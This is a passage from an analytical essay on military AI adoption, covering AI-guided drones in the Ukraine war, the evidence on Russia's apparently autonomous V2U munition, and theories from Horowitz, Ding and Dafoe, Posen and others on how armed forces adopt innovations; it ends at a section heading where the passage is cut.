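The best-known figure from the war is that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. People CSIS interviewed at several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on it. Their agreement is some support, but nobody gave the same pilots the same targets with and without the software, and some of the companies sell it. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50 percent of the time by hand, so part of the gap may come from who was flying. A drone counts as reaching its target if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of it, which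 may disable a tank without destroying it.

The modules would be worth buying even if the 75 percent success rate is far too high. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $300, while CSIS had reported $50 to $100. If the drone itself costs $500, each hit without the module costs about $3,300 in drones at a 15 percent success rate. Adding a $300 module and raising the success rate to 75 percent would cut that to about $1,070. The module would pay for itself at any success rate above 24 percent.

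For a skilled pilot who hits 40 percent of the time without the module, each hit costs $1,250, so the saving is much smaller. Most of the benefit goes to beginners, which is relevant to why Ukraine wanted the modules.

### How good the evidence on the V2U is

Russia seems to have gone further with the V2U, a loitering munition that carries up to 3 kg of explosive. Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, claimed in June 2025 that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets", as quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). HUR serves one side in the war, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) sensibly added "if these reports are true". There is even less evidence of how many V2Us Russia flies. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is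 striking targets in Ukraine* relays a Telegram post in which Serhii Flash, a Ukrainian commentator on electronic warfare, counted 30 to 50 flights a day in May 2025.

The wreckage is better evidence. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-data modems, so an operator could have been involved. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. They carried an Nvidia computer that reportedly runs image-recognition software.

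The drone had no radio, so no one could have picked its target in flight. Someone could have entered coordinates before launch, and the drone's computer doesn't quite rule this out, because the drone also needs it to navigate by camera. But the software recognizes vehicles and people, so the computer is more likely there to select targets. CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system seems about right.

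One reported attack by V2U drones is weaker evidence of group decision-making than it first appears. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as a decision by the group, but the drones that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected them. The idea that V2Us recognize one another by markings painted on their wings is also an inference, as CSIS acknowledges.

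The same study reports that Russia kept deploying and modifying the V2U despite civilian casualties. If so, the army kept flying it despite evidence of a serious defect. That makes it the best candidate in the war for premature delegation, at least by any standard that counts harm to civilians.

Most Russian drones with AI are much simpler. The Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft that originally cost about $300, locks onto a moving, high-contrast object that its operator has picked out, but it can't tell a tank from a bus. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, its better-known and far more expensive loitering munition. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says it has sophisticated terminal guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one of its showpiece strikes thought a person had probably flown it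 all the way to the target.

### Why nearly every drone still has a pilot

Steckler found in August 2026 that unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one pilot and often a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Soldiers say a new FPV pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. An army that expected to replace its pilots soon would have little reason to train them for that long.

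Technical limits explain much of this. The best object-detection software performs roughly 30 percent worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory. It also has to distinguish working tanks from burnt-out ones and from the inflatable and plywood decoys that both armies put out. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning generally still need an operator, for instance to identify the target.

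Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Because the connection doesn't use radio, it can't be jammed or blocked by hills, and the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable's weight reduces range and payload, but Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use it.

Swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves, have made less progress than their publicity suggests. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, though he sells autonomy and had a commercial incentive to say the opposite. The swarms that do fly still have at least one pilot.

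This had changed somewhat by the autumn of 2026. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's current drone, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot selected an old car, the drone locked on, and its computer flew the last stretch, which can be up to 500 metres. Automatic targeting, the third step in the company's five-step plan, was already in testing in March 2025, but the drone it showed reporters nineteen months later was still doing the first step.

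Other reports from the same weeks suggest that target recognition is spreading faster. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that Ukraine, like Russia, increasingly uses drones that find, follow and destroy targets, although soldiers say that people still decide whether to attack. Both can be true if a person approves what the software has found. In September, UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) reported that the technology could not yet completely replace the operator. But developers warn in Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) that autonomous weapons are getting closer, and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

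### Which pressure did the work

Jamming is the obvious reason Ukraine bought terminal guidance, and a race in AI isn't needed to explain the purchases. If Russia had the same jammers and no AI of its own, Ukraine would almost certainly still have bought the modules, since terminal guidance makes each hit so much cheaper.

But jamming can't be the only cause. If it were, demand for self-guiding drones should have dropped once engineers had fibre-optic cable, a link that nobody can jam. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS studies, that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. No good public evidence shows that it reached that share, but by August 2026 many FPV drones had some AI, even as cable spread.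 The cable's weight is part of the explanation.

Ukraine's shortage of good pilots is probably another reason it uses autonomy. Terminal guidance lets Ukraine use less skilled pilots, though it doesn't replace the crew. According to CSIS, learning to use the autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, and the modules help beginners far more than experts.

The shortage of soldiers has influenced what Ukraine wants more than what it has delegated to AI so far. Officers and manufacturers told CSIS that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more soldiers. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the machines remotely and left no decisions to software.

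There is little sign that the need for speed pushed either side to let AI choose targets. Signal lag makes it harder for a pilot to hit a moving truck, but terminal guidance solves this by steering the drone after the pilot has chosen the target. Speed does create pressure to automate the choice of targets when shooting down incoming drones, as it long has in air defence.

The clearest case of one army copying the other is the fibre-optic drone. Senior Ukrainians at first resisted it as too low-tech, according to a defence analyst whom Steckler interviewed. Russia gained an early advantage, and demand from the front then overrode those doubts. Competition worked as expected in theory, but it spread a device that keeps the pilot in control. Ukraine has not copied the V2U in the same way, or not yet. Sixteen months after HUR published its findings, Ukrainian officers were still saying that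 people make the decision to attack. They have an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check individual flights, but there is also no good evidence of a Ukrainian V2U.

Jamming explains why Russia built the V2U to act without an operator, but it doesn't really explain why Russia removed the modem and gave up any chance of stopping the drone. Removing the modem left Russia's enemies with no signal to jam, but a drone that can finish an attack alone would keep most of that protection with a modem on board. Russia may have wanted to save money or hide the drone's radio emissions. It is unlikely to have been matching Ukraine, which had no comparable drone.

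CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says Russia and Ukraine have both invested heavily in unmanned systems to stay ahead of each other. This rivalry made both armies adopt new equipment faster. But the decisions they gave to software seem to have depended mainly on jamming and the supply of good drone pilots.

### Whether two weeks of testing is enough

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. The process can now take as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk of getting equipment that fails at the front, the soldier answered that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it."

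This policy is sound for a cheap drone whose pilot picks the target. The usual failure is a miss, which costs a few hundred dollars and is visible on the pilot's screen. A two-year trial would also show little about how the drone performs against the jammers in use by the end of it. Longer testing would have left soldiers without a useful weapon, and use at the front gave better evidence than a test range could.

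Weapons that are fielded quickly still need testing in realistic conditions. The United States rushed the Switchblade, a loitering munition that costs roughly $100,000, into its Replicator programme for fielding thousands of drones quickly. The Switchblade did poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had been too limited to prepare it for the jamming there. Ukrainian units had the conditions needed for such testing every day.

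"Stop using it" depends on somebody noticing the failure, and the method breaks down when software starts choosing targets. A pilot who steers a drone into the wrong vehicle may see the mistake, but a V2U with no modem sends back no video, so the crew that launched it may never learn that it hit the wrong one. The people who do find out are on the other side of the front and have no say in whether the army launches another.

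Small trials don't provide enough evidence either. Suppose a drone that selects its own targets makes 100 test flights and never picks a wrong one. Its true error rate could still be 3 percent, because a drone with that rate would complete 100 flights without a mistake about one time in twenty. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day. If all of them chose their own targets with that error rate, they would attack about 270 wrong targets a day.

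Two weeks was therefore reasonable for the drones Ukraine was approving, but it would be too short for drones that select targets. The danger is that a software update could turn the first kind into the second. CSIS noted in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, it is hard to write a rule that requires longer tests after such an update.

### What other armies take from the war

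Ukrainian officials have described their country as a "war lab for the future", and foreign companies have used it as one. The American manufacturer Skydio first sent a drone that used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers easily defeated it. Skydio's teams then visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and built a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

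Governments also copy finished weapons. The American LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed, the type that Russia has launched in large numbers at Ukraine. The maker of LUCAS won a contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was used in combat against Iran less than a year later. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, a fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall came first with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The lessons here are about price, mass production and cable, and neither drone required anyone to let a machine choose targets.

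Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a working exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They think wars like the one in Ukraine are likely to accelerate competition in military AI, because they show what works and spread it. Their example of Mexican drug cartels suggests that not all of the spread can be traced to Ukraine. Cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before reports emerged that cartel members had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The paper finds that human skill, rather than AI, has spread to such groups so far.

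Recognition software is harder to reuse in a different war than an airframe. Ukrainian engineers constantly retrain theirs on new combat footage because Russian forces keep changing their camouflage and decoys. A navy preparing for war around Taiwan has no such footage, and it could infer little about how the software would perform against its own targets from good results against Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields.

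Fast approval is the easiest lesson from Ukraine to copy, but also to misapply. Ukraine shortened its trials when much of the testing was already happening in combat. A ministry at peace can adopt a two-week deadline by signing an order, just as the Pentagon cut its testing staff, but it can't order thousands of flights a day against a real enemy. If it shortens its trials anyway, it will know less about its weapons.

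## Money and organization: who can adopt a military innovation

A state that fears a rival's new weapon may still be unable to copy it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and armed forces that can change their recruiting, training and operations to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory and has since applied it to AI. The theory is relevant to premature delegation because armed forces can't hand decisions to an AI system they are unable to field.

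### What it takes to adopt

Horowitz studies major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new machine alone doesn't qualify. With the aircraft carrier, the innovation was using the ship as a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Other states begin to respond once someone has shown what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the nuclear bomb at Hiroshima.

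Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for the resources a state must mobilize to adopt an innovation. The main indicator is the price of each unit. He also considers whether the underlying technology has a commercial market, since companies then pay for much of the development and sell the results widely. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) gives the example of nineteenth-century railways, which moved armies quickly but also carried goods. Commercial demand led to dense networks in many countries, so no army kept a lasting lead. Stealth technology has no civilian buyers, and other states have found it unusually hard to copy.

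Organizational capital is a force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. It is harder to measure than money, and Horowitz uses three indicators, which the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* sets out:

- **Critical task focus** is how narrowly a force defines its job, which he judges from internal documents. The US Army in Vietnam put so much emphasis on overwhelming firepower that it struggled to adopt counterinsurgency methods.
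- **Experimentation** is how much of its budget a force spends on trying out new ways of fighting.
- **Organizational age** is the time since the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost. Older forces tend to have more people whose status depends on existing methods and who can block new ones.

Horowitz judges how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the force that adopted it first. This makes the theory awkward to apply to something new. He wrote in 2018 that no use of AI yet amounted to a military innovation, so he had no first adopter to examine.

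High financial costs and the need to reorganize both slow an innovation's spread, but they favour different states. Expensive innovations "help the rich get richer", Horowitz said in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010). Innovations that require a lot of reorganization are more dangerous to the leading power, whose routines suit the old way of fighting, and they give the first adopter a longer advantage. If an innovation is cheap and fits existing routines, everyone soon has it and the first adopter gains little.

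A state that can't adopt an innovation can look for a way to counter it, ally itself with a state that has it, or stay neutral. The same choices exist with AI. A state facing a rival's autonomous drones could buy jammers, nets and decoys, or rely on an ally for protection, without delegating anything to software.

### Battle fleets, carriers and bombs

Horowitz tested the theory on four innovations that differ in cost and in how much reorganization they require. The ratings below are his, as the Yale Review reports them.

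| Innovation | Cost | Organizational demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle fleets | Medium | Medium | New naval powers gained on Britain |
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies adopted it |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Few states built them, and many relied on an ally's |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | A minority of armed groups adopted it |

The dreadnought, a fast battleship armed with heavy guns, made older battleships obsolete. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he found that this eventually helped Germany, which had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon, while Britain's existing fleet had become partly a burden.

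Aircraft carriers show how much organization can matter. Britain built the first one in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and mainly wanted aircraft to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had similar technology and turned the carrier into a striking force. Other navies found this hard to copy even after seeing the results, because it requires launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with other ships. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Most states chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

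Money was the main obstacle to acquiring nuclear weapons. The cost has fallen as knowledge has spread, and a state can pay for a nuclear programme gradually. But the Yale Review objects that North Korea built the bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea gave up its programme once it had American protection. How much a state wants nuclear weapons seems to matter at least as much as whether it can afford them. This is consistent with Horowitz's view that capacity is necessary for adoption but doesn't fully explain it.

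### Why most armed groups never used suicide bombers

Suicide bombing is the clearest example of Horowitz's reasoning, because there were enough groups to compare statistically. Horowitz notes in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* that a suicide bomb is commonly said to cost $150, so a lack of money can't explain why most groups never used one.

The organizational demands of suicide bombing are much greater. A group ordinarily trains its members to escape and to withstand interrogation, but a suicide bomber needs neither skill. The group has to recruit people who are willing to kill themselves, and it may lose experienced members with every attack. Horowitz therefore expected groups with established methods to resist the tactic. Hezbollah, which made it famous, carried out its first suicide attack in 1982, the year he gives for its founding. Older groups such as the Provisional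 IRA and the Basque group ETA didn't adopt it. The IRA did use drivers to deliver car bombs, but it forced them to do so by threatening their families.

Groups also needed know-how. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members when it began planning the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa, but Osama bin Laden still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite the two groups' religious differences. Hamas members apparently learned from Hezbollah too, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992.

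Horowitz then compared 233 groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Among religiously motivated groups, he estimates the chance of adopting suicide bombing at 50 to 60 percent for those up to five years old, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. Among other groups, the estimated chance in the early years never exceeds 7.5 percent, and age makes no significant difference. He suggests that religious networks passed on the know-how and that younger groups found it easier to use.

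### Unable or unwilling

Two other political scientists, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argue in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) that suicide bombing doesn't support the theory once they correct the design of the study. Horowitz published a reply, and they answered it in *Authors' Response* (2015).

Their most damaging point is that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group had disappeared long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old. The high adoption rate he reports for groups in their first five years is thus the rate for groups founded from about 2001 onwards. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the September 11 attacks. Their founders may have wanted to use suicide attacks from the start, in which case flexibility had little to do with their adopting the tactic.

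Horowitz replied that what matters is whether a group had formed its habits before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s. This is a reasonable reading of his theory, but it doesn't fix the problem with the measure. Groups founded later had also seen more suicide attacks by others, and could have copied the tactic even if they were no more flexible than earlier groups.

The Gillis also object that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in the tactic. If a group had no use for suicide bombers, its never using them doesn't show that it was unable to. They measured the incentive by counting the enemy's armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, on the theory that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks can't get through. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the tactic. With this measure included, Horowitz's main variable was no longer significant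 at the usual 5 percent level in seven of nine models. The Gillis also tried measuring rigidity by a group's size instead of its age. They took the theory to predict that larger groups would be less likely to adopt the tactic, but larger groups were no less likely to adopt it, and sometimes more likely.

Armoured vehicles are a crude measure of this incentive. Horowitz pointed out that most suicide attacks hit stationary targets such as police stations, which a country can guard well or badly however many tanks it has. The Gillis accept that the measure is imperfect, but their objection to how Horowitz calculated age doesn't depend on it and is enough to make the statistical result unreliable.

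The theory survives this. The Gillis call Horowitz's book a "cornerstone" of the field, and their own work on drones finds that organizational problems do limit their spread. But without the suicide-bombing result, the theory depends more on a few naval and nuclear cases, where it is easy to decide afterwards that whoever succeeded must have had the right organization. The Yale Review warns of this circularity. Horowitz tries to avoid it by measuring organizational capital before an innovation appears, which is the right approach but hard to do with such loose indicators.

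The distinction between ability and will also matters for AI. No one has shown that Ukraine has fielded an equivalent of Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that apparently chooses its own targets. Ukrainian companies make recognition and guidance software, so a lack of capacity is at most part of the explanation. Someone who counted only the weapons in service could mistake Ukraine's restraint for inability.

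### The slow spread of electricity

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think that theories based on aircraft carriers and nuclear bombs fit AI badly. In *Engines of power* (2023), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefit only after other technologies change. They expect AI's military effects to be broad and slow, with some coming indirectly, through factories that can produce more weapons.

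Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, but not the decisive weapons, such as destructive rays, that people in the 1880s and 1890s had imagined. The physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and British warships carried radio by 1900, but the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network in 1914. Germany didn't fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. Skilled people were scarce. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

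Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them gain most from a general-purpose technology. They compare Britain with Russia, whose army worked hard to electrify, training scientists, subsidizing companies and becoming good at electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it relied on imported parts that stopped arriving once the war began. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. German forces learned that army's marching orders from its communications, won the battle and took 100,000 prisoners.

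Russia could have been bad at adopting new technology in general. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few uses outside the military. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because even submarines depended partly on the broad industry that Russia lacked. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines, and that this was one of the main weaknesses of its submarines. They also acknowledge that electricity is a single case.

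### Two forecasts for AI

In his 2018 article, Horowitz also compared AI with electricity, but he left open how fast military AI would spread. If the most useful military AI grew out of commercial products, he thought, companies would spread it around the world and the gap between armed forces would narrow. If the most important uses had no civilian equivalent, they would be harder to copy and early adopters would keep their lead.

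Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that commercial technology necessarily narrows the gap between militaries. Buying one dynamo doesn't electrify an army, and downloading a capable model likewise gains it little unless it has engineers to adapt the model to hundreds of tasks. They think a wide base of competent engineers matters more than a few star researchers. Horowitz would accept some of this. He wrote that computing costs might exclude poorer states, and that forces with the same equipment can get very different results from it, as Germany and France did with tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940. Much of the disagreement is about whether adoption means having the technology or having rebuilt the force around it.

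They also differ on timing. Horowitz was writing about the next two decades, while Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, major effects could take until around the 2050s. By 2026, roughly fifteen years after the breakthroughs in deep learning, the United States had used its targeting software, Maven, in a large air campaign, and many Ukrainian drones carried some AI. This seems to favor Horowitz, although a few successful systems don't show that a whole force has changed. Electricity also had striking early military uses. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, only sixteen years after Hertz's demonstration, but then failed to equip its army with working communications. Even so, the 2050s is probably too late, because a military can install new software much faster than it could wire a fleet, and Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that the delay has been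 getting shorter with each new general-purpose technology.

Horowitz expected states to feel pressure to hurry whether AI spread slowly or rapidly. If it spread slowly, they would fear falling behind a rival they couldn't quickly copy, and if it spread rapidly, they would have to race just to keep up. Like Scharre, he thought AI progress was hard to observe, and he expected states to assume the worst. But if Ding and Dafoe are right, a lead of a few months in one application is worth little, and a state would do better to train engineers than to skip tests.

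### A module, a target list and a battle plan

Adoption-capacity theory gives quite different predictions for three military uses of AI. The ratings here are judgements, made by applying Horowitz's indicators to the systems as they stood in 2026.

| Use | Cost | Organizational demand | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance module | Low | Low | It spreads fast, and nobody stays ahead for long |
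| Targeting software | Medium to high | Moderate to adopt, high to check properly | Rich states adopt it first, and others with good sensors catch up |
| AI in command | Low for drafting plans, high for directing forces | High | Few forces use it fully, and the first to do so keeps a longer lead |

A guidance module for an FPV drone is cheap and quick to learn, and it doesn't change the crew, the chain of command or anyone's promotion prospects. The theory predicts that both sides in a war will soon have such modules, as Russia and Ukraine both do. It would not predict such a quick spread for swarms. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2020), says that replacing a small number of crewed fighters with cheap drones, with one pilot controlling many of them, would be extremely disruptive for an air force like America's.

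Targeting software is cheap to copy once someone has written it, but it needs drones or satellites to supply images and networks to carry them. In 2018, Horowitz classed Maven as easy to adopt because software that sorts drone video doesn't threaten any high-status job. By 2026, Maven was also helping to choose weapons, and a far smaller staff could do the targeting work. That change is large enough that "easy" is no longer quite right. Maven may still meet little resistance, since the jobs it removes belong mostly to analysts and staff officers, not to the pilots who run air forces.

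This makes adoption easier but is bad for safety, because those analysts were also the people who noticed mistakes. A force has to reorganize to check a much longer list of targets properly, but the software will produce the list even if the force hasn't reorganized. The theory accounts for what it takes to put a system to use, but not for the additional effort needed to use it well.

Command is the most demanding use of AI for a military to adopt. Horowitz expected that forces would need to create new specialties and promote people who understand both military operations and the software. He also thought that programs for managing a battle would have few commercial equivalents and so would spread slowly. Commercial language models have weakened that second expectation, because a headquarters can use one to draft a plan even though companies built them for civilian customers. Software that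 directs units in real time, under jamming and with incomplete information, still has no obvious civilian counterpart.

The cost of trying AI in a headquarters has therefore fallen much faster than the difficulty of reorganizing one. Many forces will probably use AI to draft plans years before they have trained enough officers to judge those plans. These forces will look like adopters but won't yet meet Horowitz's definition of adoption.

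### Whether rich but unprepared states are the most dangerous

Adoption-capacity theory addresses which states adopt a military innovation, but not whether they do so safely. It therefore doesn't imply that states with plenty of money, a rival they fear and little organizational capital are the most likely to field AI they don't understand. That inference is tempting because these states can afford the system, their fear gives them a reason to hurry, and they lack the organization to discover how it fails.

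Horowitz's cases mostly count against the inference that a military without the right organization will adopt a technology anyway and misuse it. The Soviet navy's organizational problems left it without effective carrier warfare, which is different from having carriers and misusing them. A carrier that can't recover its aircraft is an obvious failure. The inference can only hold for systems that seem to work even when unskilled people use them. Targeting software is like this, because a list of wrong targets looks much like a list of right ones.

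Russia's army in 1914 fits better. It belonged to a great power and had spent money on electrical technology, but it sent messages by radio and telegraph without enough people who could encrypt them. Its communications seemed to work while also giving its plans to the enemy. But Russia mainly lacked equipment and technical skill, which Ding and Dafoe emphasize, rather than the flexibility that Horowitz tries to measure with age and task focus. Ding and Dafoe also give no sign that fear of a rival led the army to put its radios into service early.

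The recent evidence is mixed. Ding and Dafoe cite an assessment that Russia's civilian AI sector counts for little internationally, and Russia has fielded the V2U, the drone that is the war's likeliest case of premature delegation. This fits the inference. But Russia reportedly kept flying the drone despite civilian casualties, which suggests that it accepted the errors or cared little about them, not that it failed to understand the system. The United States has a huge civilian AI industry and spends heavily on military experiments, so the inference would place it among the safest states. But a state that knows how to test a system may still decide not to. U.S. officials cut short the V-22's tests, and the defense secretary has called testing a blocker.

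Organizational capital may even increase the risk. Horowitz treats people who can veto a change as obstacles to innovation, and they often are, but they include testers, lawyers and safety officers. A flexible force with few such people will adopt a bad system as quickly as a good one. Hegseth set up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements, to make the Pentagon more flexible in this sense. The board could make America better at adopting AI but worse at finding faults in it.

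The number of people who can test AI, relative to the number of systems a force is fielding, might be a better predictor than money or organizational age. Horowitz noted in 2018 that armed forces would need trained staff to check the quality and reliability of AI. States that import finished systems may lack these staff. Horowitz expects wealthy countries with small populations to find military AI especially attractive because it replaces soldiers they can't recruit, but buying a foreign system doesn't automatically bring the engineers who know its faults. If importers had more accidents than equally threatened states that build their own systems, that would support using testing capacity as a predictor. A state that builds its own systems can create the same shortage by cutting its testing staff while it fields more AI, as the Pentagon has done.

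## Why armed services resist new methods, and what overcomes the resistance

An armed force that can afford a new method and has the technology for it may still not want it. Its officers have built their careers on the existing methods, and its doctrine, the established teaching on how it fights, describes those methods. Scholars of military innovation have largely rejected the idea that fear of a foreign army is enough to overcome this resistance. They argue that someone inside the state must respond to the fear by issuing orders and changing budgets and promotions, though the main theories disagree about who does so. If they are right, rivalry can hurry a force into delegating decisions to AI only when people with that influence back the change.

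### Civilians, careers and culture

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, the political scientist Barry Posen argues that doctrine is one way armed forces cope with the uncertainty of war, so they are reluctant to give up a doctrine they know. He compared this explanation with one based on the balance of power, in which states change their doctrine as threats grow, and tested both on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He found that a threat moves civilian leaders to intervene, with help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who will work with civilians to change their own service.

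British air defence is the case that fits him best. After the First World War, the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed in bombers and doubted anything could stop them. It had some reason for doubt, since 200 fighters and 450 anti-aircraft guns had caused less than a third of German bomber losses in the wartime raids on Britain. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* describes how ministers worried about air defence in the early 1920s and lost interest when relations with France improved. By 1937 the German air force was growing faster than Britain could afford to match. Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, decided the RAF should put fighters ahead of bombers, and in 1938 the government changed production accordingly, against the wishes of much of the service.

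A small committee under the chemist Henry Tizard had meanwhile run the experiments that turned radar into a warning network, and Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, made it work in operations. Dowding was a maverick in Posen's sense. He had run the RAF's research, which many officers considered a dead end, and the service passed him over for its top post in 1936.

The history doesn't fit the theory perfectly. The RAF had set up a home air-defence command in 1925 and Fighter Command in 1936, so Inskip moved money towards an organisation that already existed. He also wanted to save money, and fighters cost less than bombers and were quicker to build.

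Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, argues that the decisive struggle takes place inside the service. In his view, as summarized in Griffin's survey of the field, *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), a service changes when the supporters of a "new theory of victory" win an internal argument and then gain wider support. To make the change last, senior officers who are respected for the old way of fighting create a career path for the new one, so that young officers who specialize in it can reach high command.

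The US Navy's adoption of aircraft carriers is an example of this. William Moffett had commanded a battleship before he became the first head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and he made sure that aviators had a future in the navy. From 1926, only officers with aviation qualifications could command a carrier, and ambitious officers learned to fly in middle age. Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a naval aviator at 48. In Britain, the RAF controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, so a naval officer had much less to gain from specializing in them. But Congress set the American rule on who could command a carrier, so civilians played a part in Rosen's case too.

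*The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) argues that military culture explains why the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel drew different conclusions from similar technology, the sensors and long-range precision weapons of the late Cold War. The United States built these weapons to hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. Theorists on the Soviet general staff studied them and concluded that the character of war was changing. The Pentagon took almost another decade to reach the same conclusion about its own weapons. The Israelis read the Soviet journals, followed American technology and combined the two in Lebanon in 1982. According to a review of the book, *Book review/Compte rendu*, the theory later spread through the Israeli forces in fashionable language that few people understood, with disastrous results.

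Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, points out that these three cases are not independent because they belong to one larger story. That makes it hard to separate the effect of culture from the effect of who saw what first. Culture can also lead a force to change for reasons unrelated to winning. Griffin mentions a study of Norway, whose new joint doctrine had little to do with fighting more effectively. A state might adopt AI to look modern or to be a useful ally, and an observer could easily mistake this for competition with an enemy.

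### What each theory implies for AI

If Posen is right, an alarmed defence secretary can speed up the adoption of AI considerably, and services will resist most where AI makes their own operations less predictable. Software that helps an air force do more of the bombing it already does should meet little opposition. The risk of handing decisions to AI too early would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few civilians and the officers they listen to.

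If Rosen is right, the secretary matters less, because he may leave office in three years, while an officer who joins a drone unit as a lieutenant needs two decades or more to become a general. Promotion lists would then be better evidence of change than strategy documents. Such slow change also gives a service time to teach its people how the systems fail.

Adamsky's theory implies that two rivals could have the same software and delegate different decisions to it. It also suggests that the United States will tend to field AI first and only later work out what it means for warfare. The war in Ukraine fits the theory only loosely. Only Russia is known to have fielded a drone like the V2U, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies share a Soviet past, so national culture does not easily explain the difference.

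All three theories focus mainly on people near the top. Griffin describes newer research on changes that begin with soldiers in the field. Small drones in Ukraine are a good example. According to a Hoover Institution essay on tactical innovation, their use began with units and civilian hobbyists who bought, built and modified whatever they could, without a decision by the general staff. This is probably the fastest way to get past a reluctant headquarters, but it also bypasses the testing office, which matters once software picks the targets.

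Improvisation can also leave an armed service unchanged. Griffin cites research on the British army in Afghanistan suggesting that when units adapt well on their own, the army as a whole has less reason to learn.

### Eight barriers in the US military

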